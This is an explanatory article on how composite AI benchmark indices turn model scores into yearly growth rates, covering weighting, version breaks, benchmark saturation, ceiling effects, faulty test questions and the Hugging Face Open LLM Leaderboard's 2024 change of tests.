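# How saturated tests and version changes affect the measured growth of AI capability

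## How a composite index produces a yearly growth rate

A composite index of AI capability combines each AI model's scores on several benchmarks into a single number. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and each benchmark in an index is called a component. Official statisticians also use composite indices for subjects that no single figure covers. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian Institute of Statistics, lists ten steps in building one, including choosing the data, normalising the indicators (putting them on a common scale), and weighting and aggregating them. Readers also use AI indices to measure change, by plotting the best score over time and treating its rise as the growth of AI capability. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently of their makers, calls its Intelligence Index a metric for "tracking AI progress".

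The top score on Artificial Analysis's index fell from 73 in December 2025 to 53 in September 2026, and a straight line through those two scores falls by about 27 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview shared the December score, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's site. Artificial Analysis gave the September score to both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet the best models had improved in between. In the first half of 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 on the same version of the index that gave GPT-5.2, a joint leader in December, 51, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*.

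### From answers to an index score

GPT-6 Astra's score of 53 is calculated from many graded attempts. One component of the September index, Terminal-Bench 4.0, has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer terminal. Artificial Analysis ran each task three times, for a total of 198 attempts, and Astra's score of 59.1% corresponds to 117 successes. The score is the share of attempts, across all repeats, in which the model's first answer is right, a rule that Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* calls pass@1.

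Other components take more decisions to turn into a percentage. AutomationBench-AA consists of 657 office workflows in simulated business applications. A model earns partial credit for the objectives it completes, but gets nothing for a workflow in which it breaks a guardrail, a condition it had to leave intact. Astra scored 68.5% under this rule. Without partial credit, the same run would have scored 41.6%, the share of workflows in which Astra completed every objective without a violation.

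The headline result of AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, is an Elo rating rather than a percentage. Elo ratings are computed from head-to-head comparisons, and only the differences between them have meaning. To fit the rating into the index, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,000 becomes 25%. A lead of 85 rating points, roughly what Artificial Analysis (2026) found for Astra over the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, becomes 4.25 percentage points.

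The index is then a weighted average:

I = Σ wᵢsᵢ, with Σ wᵢ = 1

Here sᵢ is the model's score on component i, in per cent, and wᵢ is that component's weight. Terminal-Bench 4.0 had a weight of 10% in September 2026, so it contributed 0.10 × 59.1 = 5.9 points to Astra's total. AutomationBench-AA had a weight of 5% and contributed 3.4 points. As long as the components and weights stay fixed, the gap between two models is the weighted sum of their score differences, Σ wᵢΔsᵢ. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points on the index, 53 to 47, and its lead of 19.2 percentage points on Terminal-Bench accounts for 1.9 of them.

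### From index scores to a slope

The frontier series is the highest index score any model has reached by each date. A new model changes the series only if it beats the previous record. The yearly growth rate is the slope of a line through the series.

The table below uses invented scores for three models and three tests. The last three columns hold the index under different recipes.

| Model | Release | Test A | Test B | Test C | A, B, C at 50/30/20 | A, B, C at 20/30/50 | B and C only, 50/50 |
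|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 Jan 2024 | 80 | 40 | 10 | 54 | 33 | 25 |
| Q | 1 Jan 2025 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 67 | 46 | 40 |
| R | 1 Jan 2026 | 96 | 80 | 40 | 80 | 63.2 | 60 |
| Slope, points a year | | | | | 13 | 15.1 | 17.5 |

Under the first recipe the frontier series runs 54, 67, 80. Least squares, the usual way of fitting a line, gives the slope

b = Σ(t − t̄)(I − Ī) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the release date in years and the bars mark averages. For three evenly spaced dates the formula reduces to half the distance from the first score to the last, here 26/2 = 13 points a year.

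An analyst can arrange the same scores into a time series in more than one way. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four. The default kept one point for each model that beat every earlier release. A daily version carried the best score forward until a better model appeared, which in the invented example puts 1 July 2025 at Q's 67. An interpolated version drew a straight line from each record to the next and would put the same day at about 73.5. Epoch AI included the interpolated version because a faster pace of releases can by itself look like faster progress. With one point per release, a month with many releases affects the fitted line more than a month with few. The paper's broad conclusions held under all four arrangements.

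### What the slope depends on

All three slopes in the table come from the same nine test results. Moving weight from Test A to Test C raises the slope from 13 to 15.1 points a year and changes the yearly gains from 13 and 13 points to 13 and 17.2. With correct arithmetic, an analyst using the original weights would report steady progress, while one using the new weights would report an acceleration.

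Removing Test A altogether gives the steepest slope, 17.5. Maintainers have a good reason to remove a test like this one, because it is close to saturation, the state of a benchmark on which the best models score so high that it barely separates them. As Epoch AI explains the problem, a really good model scores 100% and so does an extremely good one. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition that was still a component of the Artificial Analysis index in December 2025, had reached that stage: GPT-5.2 scored 99% on it and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 96%. A saturated component also holds the index back. Test A stands at 96 with a weight of 50%, so it can add at most 0.5 × 4 = 2 more points under the first recipe, however good later models are. (Gains usually shrink well before the limit, in a way that depends on the test's response curve, the relation between ability and score.)

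Replacing or dropping a test creates a version break, which is a change in an index's tests, weights or scoring that makes scores before and after it not directly comparable. Suppose the maintainers of the invented index drop Test A during 2025. The top published score then falls from Q's 67 to R's 60, although R beats Q on every test. Q has a score under both versions, 67 before the change and 40 after it, which makes it an overlap model. Claude Opus 5 is a real example. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first in August with a score of 63 and, after two revisions of the index, gave it 51 in September. Overlap models make it possible to splice two versions, which means converting scores from one to the scale of the other.

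Some old models don't become overlap models because nobody runs the new tests on them. If nobody re-scores P after Test A is dropped, the line runs through only Q and R, and its slope is 20 points a year instead of 17.5. These gaps can be large. Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of model architectures, matched 87 of its entries to Artificial Analysis pages in early November 2026 and found version 5.0 totals for only 15. Globaia, which publishes a chart of the AI race since 2023, stopped using the index that month because version 5 covered only the newest models.

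Artificial Analysis has at other times carried old models over to a new version of its index. In its review of 2025, *State of AI*, the chart of the frontier up to January 2026 uses version 4.0 throughout, so the older o1 is on the same scale as GPT-5.2. A frontier series like this has no version break, whereas a series of the top scores published at the time does. More recently, the company has moved its progress charts to a separate measure. *AI Trends* plots a Progress Index derived from item response theory, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together on one scale.

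### Points, per cent, logits and doublings

The unit can affect measured growth as much as the tests do. Scores on Test A rose from 80% for Model P to 90% for Q and 96% for R. The gains are 10 and then 6 points, or 12.5% and then 6.7% of the earlier score, so growth slows by either measure. Growth speeds up when measured in logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), and has no upper limit. P gets four answers right for each one wrong, Q gets nine and R gets 24, so their logits are 1.39, 2.20 and 3.18, and the gains are 0.81 and then 0.98.

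Index maintainers usually report results in points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025), for instance, placed that model 3 points above GPT-5.1. Within one version of an index, a point is a fixed amount of weighted test score. It is much less certain that a point is also a fixed amount of ability, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has that property.

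Doublings are a suitable measure of growth for quantities that have a true zero and grow by multiplication. The best-known example in AI is the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates models. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate, often 50%. Going from one hour to four is two doublings, and so is going from ten hours to forty. Every doubling is the same height on a logarithmic axis, so Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon before fitting a straight line.

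A trend that looks gentle in one of these units can look explosive in another. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models from many different benchmarks on one capability scale, and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They then compared their capability scores, C, with METR's time horizons and arrived at the conversion

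time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

An extra 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year means the horizon doubles roughly every four months. The paper's main text gives "around 5 months", but the calculation in its footnote comes to four. The accuracy of the conversion depends on the underlying fit, which was fairly close (R² = 0.85).

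Percentage growth causes the most trouble because it depends on where the scale puts zero. Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point, since adding the same constant to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty fits the data equally well. They chose the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 1.81 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scores 2.65, a rise of 46%. Epoch AI's running index uses the same method but a different scale. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at medium effort at 150, a rise of 15%. The difference in effort setting cannot explain much of the gap between the two percentages. For a 15% rise on the first scale, GPT-5 at medium effort would have to score about 2.09, no better than the older GPT-4.5.

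Temperature has the same property. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is a rise of 100%, but the same change in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, is a rise of 36%. Open Measure's *Basic Empirical Operations*, which reproduces the psychologist S. S. Stevens's 1946 account of measurement, gives the general rule. One such scale converts to another by x′ = ax + b, and calling one value twice another is meaningless on these scales. Subtracting one value from another removes b, so the ratio between two gaps stays the same after conversion. If one gap is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

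Epoch AI's choice of 130 and 150 is an example of rebasing, which means resetting an index's reference point or units. Artificial Analysis did something similar to one component in June 2026, when it reset the Elo ratings of GDPval-AA, a test of professional work, so that human performance equals 1,000.

The zero point of the Intelligence Index is partly a matter of convention. Astra scores 53, which is 13% above GPT-5.6 Sol's 47. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15% in the index, and a rating of 500 on it counts as zero. If the company had counted from a rating of 0 instead, each model would score 3.75 points higher. Astra would still lead by 6 points, but its lead would be 12%.

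## How scores flatten near the top of a test

As scores approach 100%, gains shrink even if models keep improving at the same pace. This is called the ceiling effect, and its strength at any given score depends on the shape of the response curve.

### The logistic response curve

The usual choice is a logistic curve. If θ is a model's ability and z is a question's difficulty, both in logits, the chance of a correct answer is

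p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − z)))

A model whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of success. Each extra logit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72.

Anyone who summarizes a benchmark by the share of correct answers has more or less accepted the logistic curve, as Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) show in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's total score contains all the information its answers give about its ability, and that, at a given ability, the answer to one question doesn't affect the chance of getting another right. Suppose a model gets exactly one of two questions right. The total is the same whichever question it was, so the ratio between the chances of the two outcomes must be the same for weak and strong models. That ratio is the odds of success on one question divided by the odds on the other. On a logit scale,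 the curves for any two questions are therefore parallel, and the logit of success on any one question can serve as the measure of ability. Real benchmarks meet these conditions only roughly.

The slope of the curve is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

It is steepest at 50% and falls towards zero at either end. The table shows what one extra logit adds at different starting scores.

| Score before | Score after one more logit | Gain in points | Slope at the start, points per logit |
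|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73.1% | 23.1 | 25 |
| 90% | 96.1% | 6.1 | 9 |
| 95% | 98.1% | 3.1 | 4.75 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 | 1 |

A real test mixes easy and hard questions, so its score is an average of many such curves, and its slope is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. That average can be much lower than the overall score suggests. If a model has a 99% chance on half the questions and a 1% chance on the other half, it scores 50%, but one more logit of ability adds less than 2 points. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) build a more general model on the same idea, in which a question separates the best models most sharply when its difficulty is close to their ability, so the useful part of a benchmark shrinks to its hardest questions as models improve.

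### What saturated components do to an average

For an index with weights wᵢ, if each component follows a single logistic curve and ability rises equally on all of them, the slope is

dI/dθ = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

For a saturated component, pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is close to zero. In the invented example below, half of the index consists of tests at 97% and the other half of tests at 50%. Ability rises by exactly one logit a year. (Gains are calculated before rounding.)

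| Year | Saturated half | Other half | Index | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0 | 50.0 | 73.5 | |
| 1 | 98.9 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 88.1 | 93.8 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 99.8 | 95.3 | 97.6 | 3.7 |

In the first year, the saturated half of the tests contributes only 0.9 of the index's 12.5-point gain. An index made of the other half alone would have gained 23.1 points. The difference is larger in percentages because the saturated tests also raise the starting level, so the full index rises 17% while the other would have risen 46%. By the third year the yearly gain has dropped by 70%, although growth in ability never slowed.

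### Why the real ceiling is often below 100%

Some benchmark questions have a wrong answer in the key, and others are too ambiguous to have a single right answer. A model that answers such a question sensibly may get no credit. If these questions take away 6% of the marks, a perfect model would score c = 94%. The observed score is then s = c × p, where p is the success rate on the sound questions, and the slope becomes s(1 − s/c). At a score of 90%, the slope is 3.8 points per logit, compared with 9 on a test without these questions.

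Six per cent is a realistic share of faulty questions for a test. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, and *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimates that 6.49% of them are faulty. The rate varies widely by subject. In virology, 57% of the questions analysed had an error, most often a wrong answer in the key. Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, are invalid. Correcting them moved DeepSeek-R1 from third lowest to second place in the rankings.

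A small share of bad questions can reorder strong models on an easy test because those models make so few real mistakes. Much of the difference between their scores then comes from how often each one happens to match a wrong answer key. Bad questions also make it easy to dismiss a model's real failures as errors in the test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that frontier models still failed at some elementary word problems.

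Error rates can be far higher on harder tests. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems maintained by Epoch AI, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. An update in June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). If all those errors had made it impossible to get credit for the problem, the highest possible score would have been 58%, and every measured gain, at any level, would have been 42% too small. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose after the correction while the rankings stayed broadly similar, which would be expected if the errors had lowered all models' scores by about the same proportion.

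*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the largest discrepancies. Physicists audited six benchmarks, including some in the Artificial Analysis index. For the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, they examined 152 apparent failures and attributed only four to the model. One automatic grader had given no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity in the form √6P/18. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the three expert-written benchmarks were as follows.

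| Benchmark | Questions before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt (advanced problems across physics) | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

These three comparisons differ in strength. On Humanity's Last Exam, the model earned the equivalent of about 95 correct answers before the audit and 91 after it, so its score rose because the audit removed 86 questions. The auditors also checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, so flawed questions that it passed at least once stayed in and inflated its corrected score. But Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose failures played no part in the selection, also gained 29 and 24 points.

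The CMT-Benchmark result is easier to interpret than the CritPt result because the grader stayed the same before and after the repairs and only one question was dropped. The experts repaired 29 of the other 49. The auditors didn't have CritPt's official solutions, so they derived their own. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% against those solutions on 56 problems before anyone repaired the wording. Most of the gap therefore comes from how the answers were judged, and any disagreement about the physics between the auditors' solutions and the official ones would remain unresolved.

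New benchmarks can inherit errors from older ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces reasoning errors from GSM8K and wrong answer keys from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, into later benchmarks that reused the questions. An index that includes several benchmarks derived from the same test can count the same errors more than once.

The ceiling is also not a hard limit. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and LabIndex, which catalogues AI benchmarks, reports an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of them, or 16, may be invalid. If no model could match the answer key on those questions, scores would stop at about 92%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3%, equivalent to about seven wrong answers, so either the estimate is too high or Astra matched the key on more than half of the invalid questions. The second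 is quite possible, because the intended answer to a badly worded question may be obvious, each question has only four options, and a model may have seen the key in training. *Are We Done with MMLU?* found models giving the answer marked correct even when the key was wrong, and suggested memorisation as a reason. When scores rise above the share of valid questions, the gains partly measure how well models predict question writers' mistakes.

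### How many benchmarks are saturated

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are also near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. When the scores bunch together well below that level, they call this stagnation.

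The definition of saturation doesn't depend on human performance, because models can still differ reliably after they pass human level. On GPQA, PhD experts score 65%. In the scores that Akhtar and colleagues collected, the top five models were all above 80% and still almost 5 points apart. A speaker on an Epoch AI podcast dated GPQA's real saturation to winter 2025, two years after the test was created.

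The study turns the definition into an index between 0 and 1:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them, a measure of how far it might vary by chance:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α]

The number of questions is n, and α is 0.5 by default. MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, had a top score of 99.2% and a fifth-best score of 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues label saturation as high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

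The study began with 190 benchmarks that appeared in 61 reports from major model developers between January 2022 and November 2025. It kept text-only tests with clear scoring, usable leaderboards and at least five appearances, then added others to cover gaps such as multilingual tests. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 (48%) had high or very high saturation, including 14 (23%) with very high saturation.

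A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression on all the recorded properties. Tests with more questions were less saturated. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, although this trend on its own was not statistically significant.

Several supposed protections made no reliable difference:

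- **Private test questions.** Public and private benchmarks looked alike, but there were only four private ones, so this is a weak test.
- **Open-ended answers.** The 31 benchmarks with free-form answers were about as saturated as the 28 with closed formats such as multiple choice.
- **Avoiding templates.** Benchmarks that generate questions from a fixed pattern did not differ significantly from the rest.
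- **More languages.** Multilingual tests were less saturated, but they were also 16 months younger on average.

Once the researchers accounted for a test's age, its popularity, measured by citations, was no longer related to saturation. Among tests of similar age, those written by experts were less saturated. Tests with documented quality problems were more saturated, but they were also older, and people have had more time to find faults in older tests.

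The 48% figure depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, the 500 questions of MATH-500 count as about 22. At α = 1, every question counts, so the standard error falls to 0.7 points and S drops from 0.92 to 0.14, which is in the low group. Only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same group when α changes from 0.5 to 1. The ranking from most to least saturated changes much less, with a correlation of 0.92. The finding about test size also follows partly from the formula, which gives a larger test a lower S for the same scores.

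The index also uses the best observed score as the ceiling, so a benchmark can rate as saturated at any score. LiveBench, which regularly gets new questions, has an S of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation. The 29 benchmarks are best understood as tests that no longer separate the top five models. Some of them may still have room for large gains, which matters for the slope of a composite index.

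### Curves fitted to past scores

If scores follow an S-shaped curve, one could try to estimate the ceiling from the curve. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) fitted a straight line, a logistic curve and a Gompertz curve (a lopsided S) to the frontier series of five benchmarks, and chose between them using the Akaike information criterion (AIC). The AIC weighs closeness of fit against the number of parameters, and a lower value is better.

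| Benchmark | Data points | Best shape | Fitted ceiling | AIC, best S-curve | AIC, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | Logistic | 94% | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | Logistic | 92% | 16.7 | 29.6 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 10 | Gompertz | 104% | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GSM8K | 10 | Line | | 44.3 | 43.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9 | Line | | 43.5 | 36.0 |

The fitted MMLU ceiling of 94% is very close to what the test's error rate would imply, but with only seven data points and an AIC difference of about 1, the match could easily be a coincidence. Only GPQA Diamond clearly favours an S-curve over a line, and models have since passed its fitted ceiling by more than 4 percentage points. The HumanEval ceiling is impossible. Both S-curves have four parameters, which is a lot to estimate from seven to ten data points, especially when scores have barely begun to level off.

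Krakauer also regressed scores on release dates. The slopes ranged from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, so measured progress was almost four times as fast on MATH as on MMLU.

Krakauer defines a benchmark's discriminability, or how well it separates models of the same period, as the standard deviation of their scores. The benchmark becomes saturated as this approaches zero. Discriminability falls near the top of a test because scores follow a logistic curve, on which the spread in scores is roughly p(1 − p) times the spread in ability, where p is the typical score. If ability has a standard deviation of half a logit, scores have a standard deviation of about 12.5 points around 50% but only 2.4 points around 95%. Unlike the index from Akhtar and colleagues, discriminability doesn't account for test size, even though a spread of 2.4 points is much stronger evidence of real differences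 between models on a test of 10,000 questions than on one of 198.

The "G" in the title is a general factor, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models. Across five benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among those released from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers specialising in different ways. Saturation could also explain some of it, because as real differences between models on a test shrink, chance accounts for more of the remaining variation in scores and the test correlates less with other tests. Seven models in each period are too few to show how much each explanation contributes.

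### Plotting error rates or logits

The usual remedy is to change the vertical axis. A rise from 90% to 95% looks small, but it halves the error rate. A plain chart of error rates only turns the score chart upside down, so the axis has to be logarithmic. Close to the ceiling this is nearly the same as plotting logits, since ln(p/(1 − p)) is then almost equal to −ln(1 − p). On a logit axis the components in the invented index above rise by exactly one unit every year, and the apparent slowdown disappears. (Multiple-choice tests also need a correction for guessing at the bottom of the scale.)

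The transformation stretches the noise along with the signal. The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing it by the slope p(1 − p) gives the standard error in logits, 1/√(np(1 − p)). Near the top this is approximately one over the square root of the number of wrong answers. For a test with 198 questions, like GPQA Diamond, the figures are:

| Score | Expected wrong answers | Standard error, points | Standard error, logits |
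|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 85% | 30 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 10 | 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 2 | 0.7 | 0.71 |

Near the top of a test, the score seems to become more precise while the estimate of ability gets worse. Epoch AI's own run of Gemini 2.5 Pro on GPQA Diamond scored 84.8% with a standard error of 2.6 points, which fits the second row. A one-logit improvement from 50% is 4.7 times the standard error of the difference between two such scores. From 95%, the same improvement is only 1.6 times the standard error, too little to rule out chance by the usual standard. Comparing the models question by question can reduce the noise. Repeated runs reduce the effect of luck in single attempts, but they don't add new questions.

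Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page shows how little the test can still measure. The company no longer runs it on new models, and the top three scores range from 94.70% to 95.45%, a difference of a question and a half. A frontier series, which keeps the highest score at each date, adds its own bias near the top of a test because that score tends to come from the luckiest of several equally good models.

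At 100% the logit is infinite. Analysts can keep it finite by adding a small constant to the counts of right and wrong answers, but the result then depends on the constant they choose. For a perfect score on 198 questions, adding half an answer to each count gives 5.98 logits, and adding a whole answer gives 5.29. METR's time horizon estimates have a similar problem when models complete nearly all of its tasks, because there are too few failures. Methods that fit the difficulty of many tests together can use results from harder tests, provided somebody has run the same models on them.

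Wrong answer keys cause a different problem that a larger test would not fix. Suppose they cap a benchmark's scores at 94%, and a model series' success rate on the correctly keyed questions rises by one logit a year, from 90% to 96.1%, 98.5% and 99.5%. The published scores are then 84.6%, 90.3%, 92.6% and 93.5%. Steady progress looks like a slowdown even after these scores are converted to logits, because a conversion that ignores the 94% ceiling gives yearly gains of 0.53, 0.30 and 0.14.

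An analyst who knows the ceiling can instead use ln(s/(c − s)), where s is the score and c is the ceiling, which restores the gains of one logit a year. However, the ceiling has to be known very precisely. At the published score of 92.6%, assuming a ceiling of 93% when it is actually 94% raises the estimate of ability by about 1.3 logits, more than a full year of progress in this example. Assuming 95% lowers the estimate by about half a logit.

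## The Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard and its change of tests in 2024

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked language models whose weights anyone could download. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran it from 2023 to 2025 and replaced all of its tests in June 2024. A team there started it because developers were publishing scores that nobody could reproduce, according to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again*. Every model answered the same questions in the same order, and the leaderboard ranked models by their average test score.

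The leaderboard opened with four tests: ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (picking the most likely continuation of a passage), MMLU and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). In November 2023 the maintainers added GSM8K, Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and DROP (a reading test). They withdrew DROP within weeks because its scoring was faulty. The other six stayed until the first version ended.

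Even adding two tests to the original four could turn a measured decline into a gain. Hugging Face's archive lists each test separately, so the four-test average can be recomputed. On the original four tests, Stability AI's StableBeluga2 from 2023 averages 71.4 and its StableLM 2 12B Chat from April 2024 averages 68.5. On all six, the older model averages 67.4 and the newer one 68.4. Most of the reversal comes from GSM8K, where the newer model scores 57.8% and the older one 35.9%.

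### Why the maintainers replaced the tests

By June 2024 the highest scores in the archive were 92.8% on HellaSwag, 91.5% on Winogrande, 89.4% on MMLU, 88.2% on GSM8K, 87.5% on ARC and 82.3% on TruthfulQA. These scores may have come from different models, and the highest average for any one model was 81.3. In their launch post for the second version, the maintainers said models were reaching baseline human performance on HellaSwag, MMLU and ARC.

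Some models also showed signs of contamination, meaning that they had trained on test questions or very similar material. GSM8K and TruthfulQA questions had turned up in datasets that developers used for fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). *Open-LLM performances are plateauing, let’s make it steep again* (Fourrier, Habib and colleagues, 2024), a draft of the post, explains how the problem spread. Hobbyists built new models by merging or fine-tuning existing ones, sometimes in more than 20 steps, and a model could inherit contamination from an earlier model whose training history had been lost. Some hobbyists also chose which models to merge by their scores on the leaderboard's own tests.

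This list covers only known cases, but a later analysis points to the same two tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divided results from the leaderboard's first version into four periods and found large jumps on GSM8K and TruthfulQA between the first and second periods. Contamination makes growth look too fast while it spreads. Once most of the leading models are contaminated, their scores have little room left to rise, and growth looks too slow.

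The third complaint was about errors. MMLU contained faulty questions, and the GSM8K set-up treated a colon as the end of an answer, which cut off longer answers from wordy models. Several models from the Chinese company 01.AI scored 0 on GSM8K for this reason and later did well on harder mathematics. If a model would otherwise have scored 60% on GSM8K, the zero lowered its leaderboard average by 10 points.

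### Six new tests and a correction for chance

The second version went online on 26 June 2024. The score ranges in the table below come from a copy of that version's final results on Hugging Face. The last column gives the largest difference each test makes between any two models' averages.

| Test | Content | Raw scores, lowest to highest | Highest normalised score | Largest effect on a gap, points |
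|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Instructions that software can check, such as including a keyword | 0–90% | 90.0 | 15.0 |
| BBH | 23 hard tasks in reasoning and language | 22–83% | 76.7 | 12.7 |
| MATH Level 5 | The hardest problems from a competition set | 0–71% | 71.5 | 11.9 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 21–47% | 29.4 | 4.9 |
| MuSR | Puzzles of about 1,000 words, such as murder mysteries | 29–60% | 38.7 | 6.5 |
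| MMLU-Pro | A harder MMLU with ten options per question | 10–73% | 70.0 | 11.7 |

Fourrier and colleagues explain the selection in their draft. Experts had reviewed MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Restricted access protected GPQA from contamination, and MuSR and MMLU-Pro were too new to have leaked widely. For BBH, IFEval and MATH, they cite wide use but no comparable safeguard. Computing costs ruled out a longer list and any test that needs a second model as a judge.

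The maintainers changed the scoring too. A model that guesses on a four-option test gets about 25%, so they rescaled each test to put guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100:

normalised score = (raw − chance) / (100 − chance) × 100

01.AI's Yi-34B got 36.7% on GPQA, whose questions have four options, so the formula gives (36.7 − 25)/75 × 100, or about 15.5. On MMLU-Pro, with ten options, its 44.1% becomes (44.1 − 10)/90 × 100 = 37.9. Scores below chance become 0, and scores on IFEval and MATH stay as they are because a model can't usefully guess there. BBH and MuSR mix questions with different numbers of options, so the leaderboard corrects each part separately. As a result, Yi-34B-200K has a higher normalised MuSR score than Yi-6B (9.4 against 7.0) despite a lower raw score (38.2% against 39.4%).

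Hugging Face pointed out that this rescaling in effect changes the tests' weights. Each test counts for a sixth of the average, so one more raw percentage point adds 0.17 to the average on MATH, 0.19 on MMLU-Pro and 0.22 on GPQA, a third more than on MATH. Models still differed little on GPQA, because nearly all scored close to chance. The gap between models on IFEval, which has the same nominal weight, could be three times as wide.

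The launch post illustrates the effect on rankings with two invented models and two tests, one with open answers and one with two options. Model A scores 0 on the first test and 52 on the second, and Model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on raw averages, 26 to 25. After the correction, A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0, so B leads by 5 to 2. (The post gives A "almost 0", which is a little low.) The correction also changed the order of real models, as the next table shows. Its raw averages are recalculated from the final results, and its ranks are among these five models only.

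| Model | Raw average | Rank | Normalised average | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWEN-14B-B100 | 54.2 | 1 | 41.9 | 1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 45.6 | 2 | 33.4 | 2 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-32K | 39.0 | 3 | 26.7 | 4 |
| PHI-4-Hindi | 38.8 | 4 | 27.5 | 3 |
| Yi-6B | 28.3 | 5 | 13.6 | 5 |

PHI-4-Hindi scores under 1% on IFEval but beats Yi-1.5-34B-32K on all four multiple-choice tests, where the correction widens the differences between scores. The gap between the first and last models grows only modestly, from 25.9 points on the raw average to 28.3 on the normalised average. The ratio between their scores changes far more, from 1.9 to 3.1, because the correction moves the zero point.

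### The top score across June 2024

Joining the best scores from both versions into one series would make capability appear to fall sharply. The best average was 81.3 on the first version and 43.0 at the launch of the second, where Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct led. The top score in the final table, from March 2025, is 52.1. A line from 81.3 to 52.1 falls by about 41 points a year, while a line through the second version's scores alone rises by about 13 points a year.

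Most of the 38-point drop came from harder tests, and the rest came from the correction for chance. In the table above, the two highest-scoring models have normalised averages about 12 points below their raw ones. If the same held for Qwen2-72B-Instruct, its raw average would have been about 55, and the correction would account for roughly a third of the drop.

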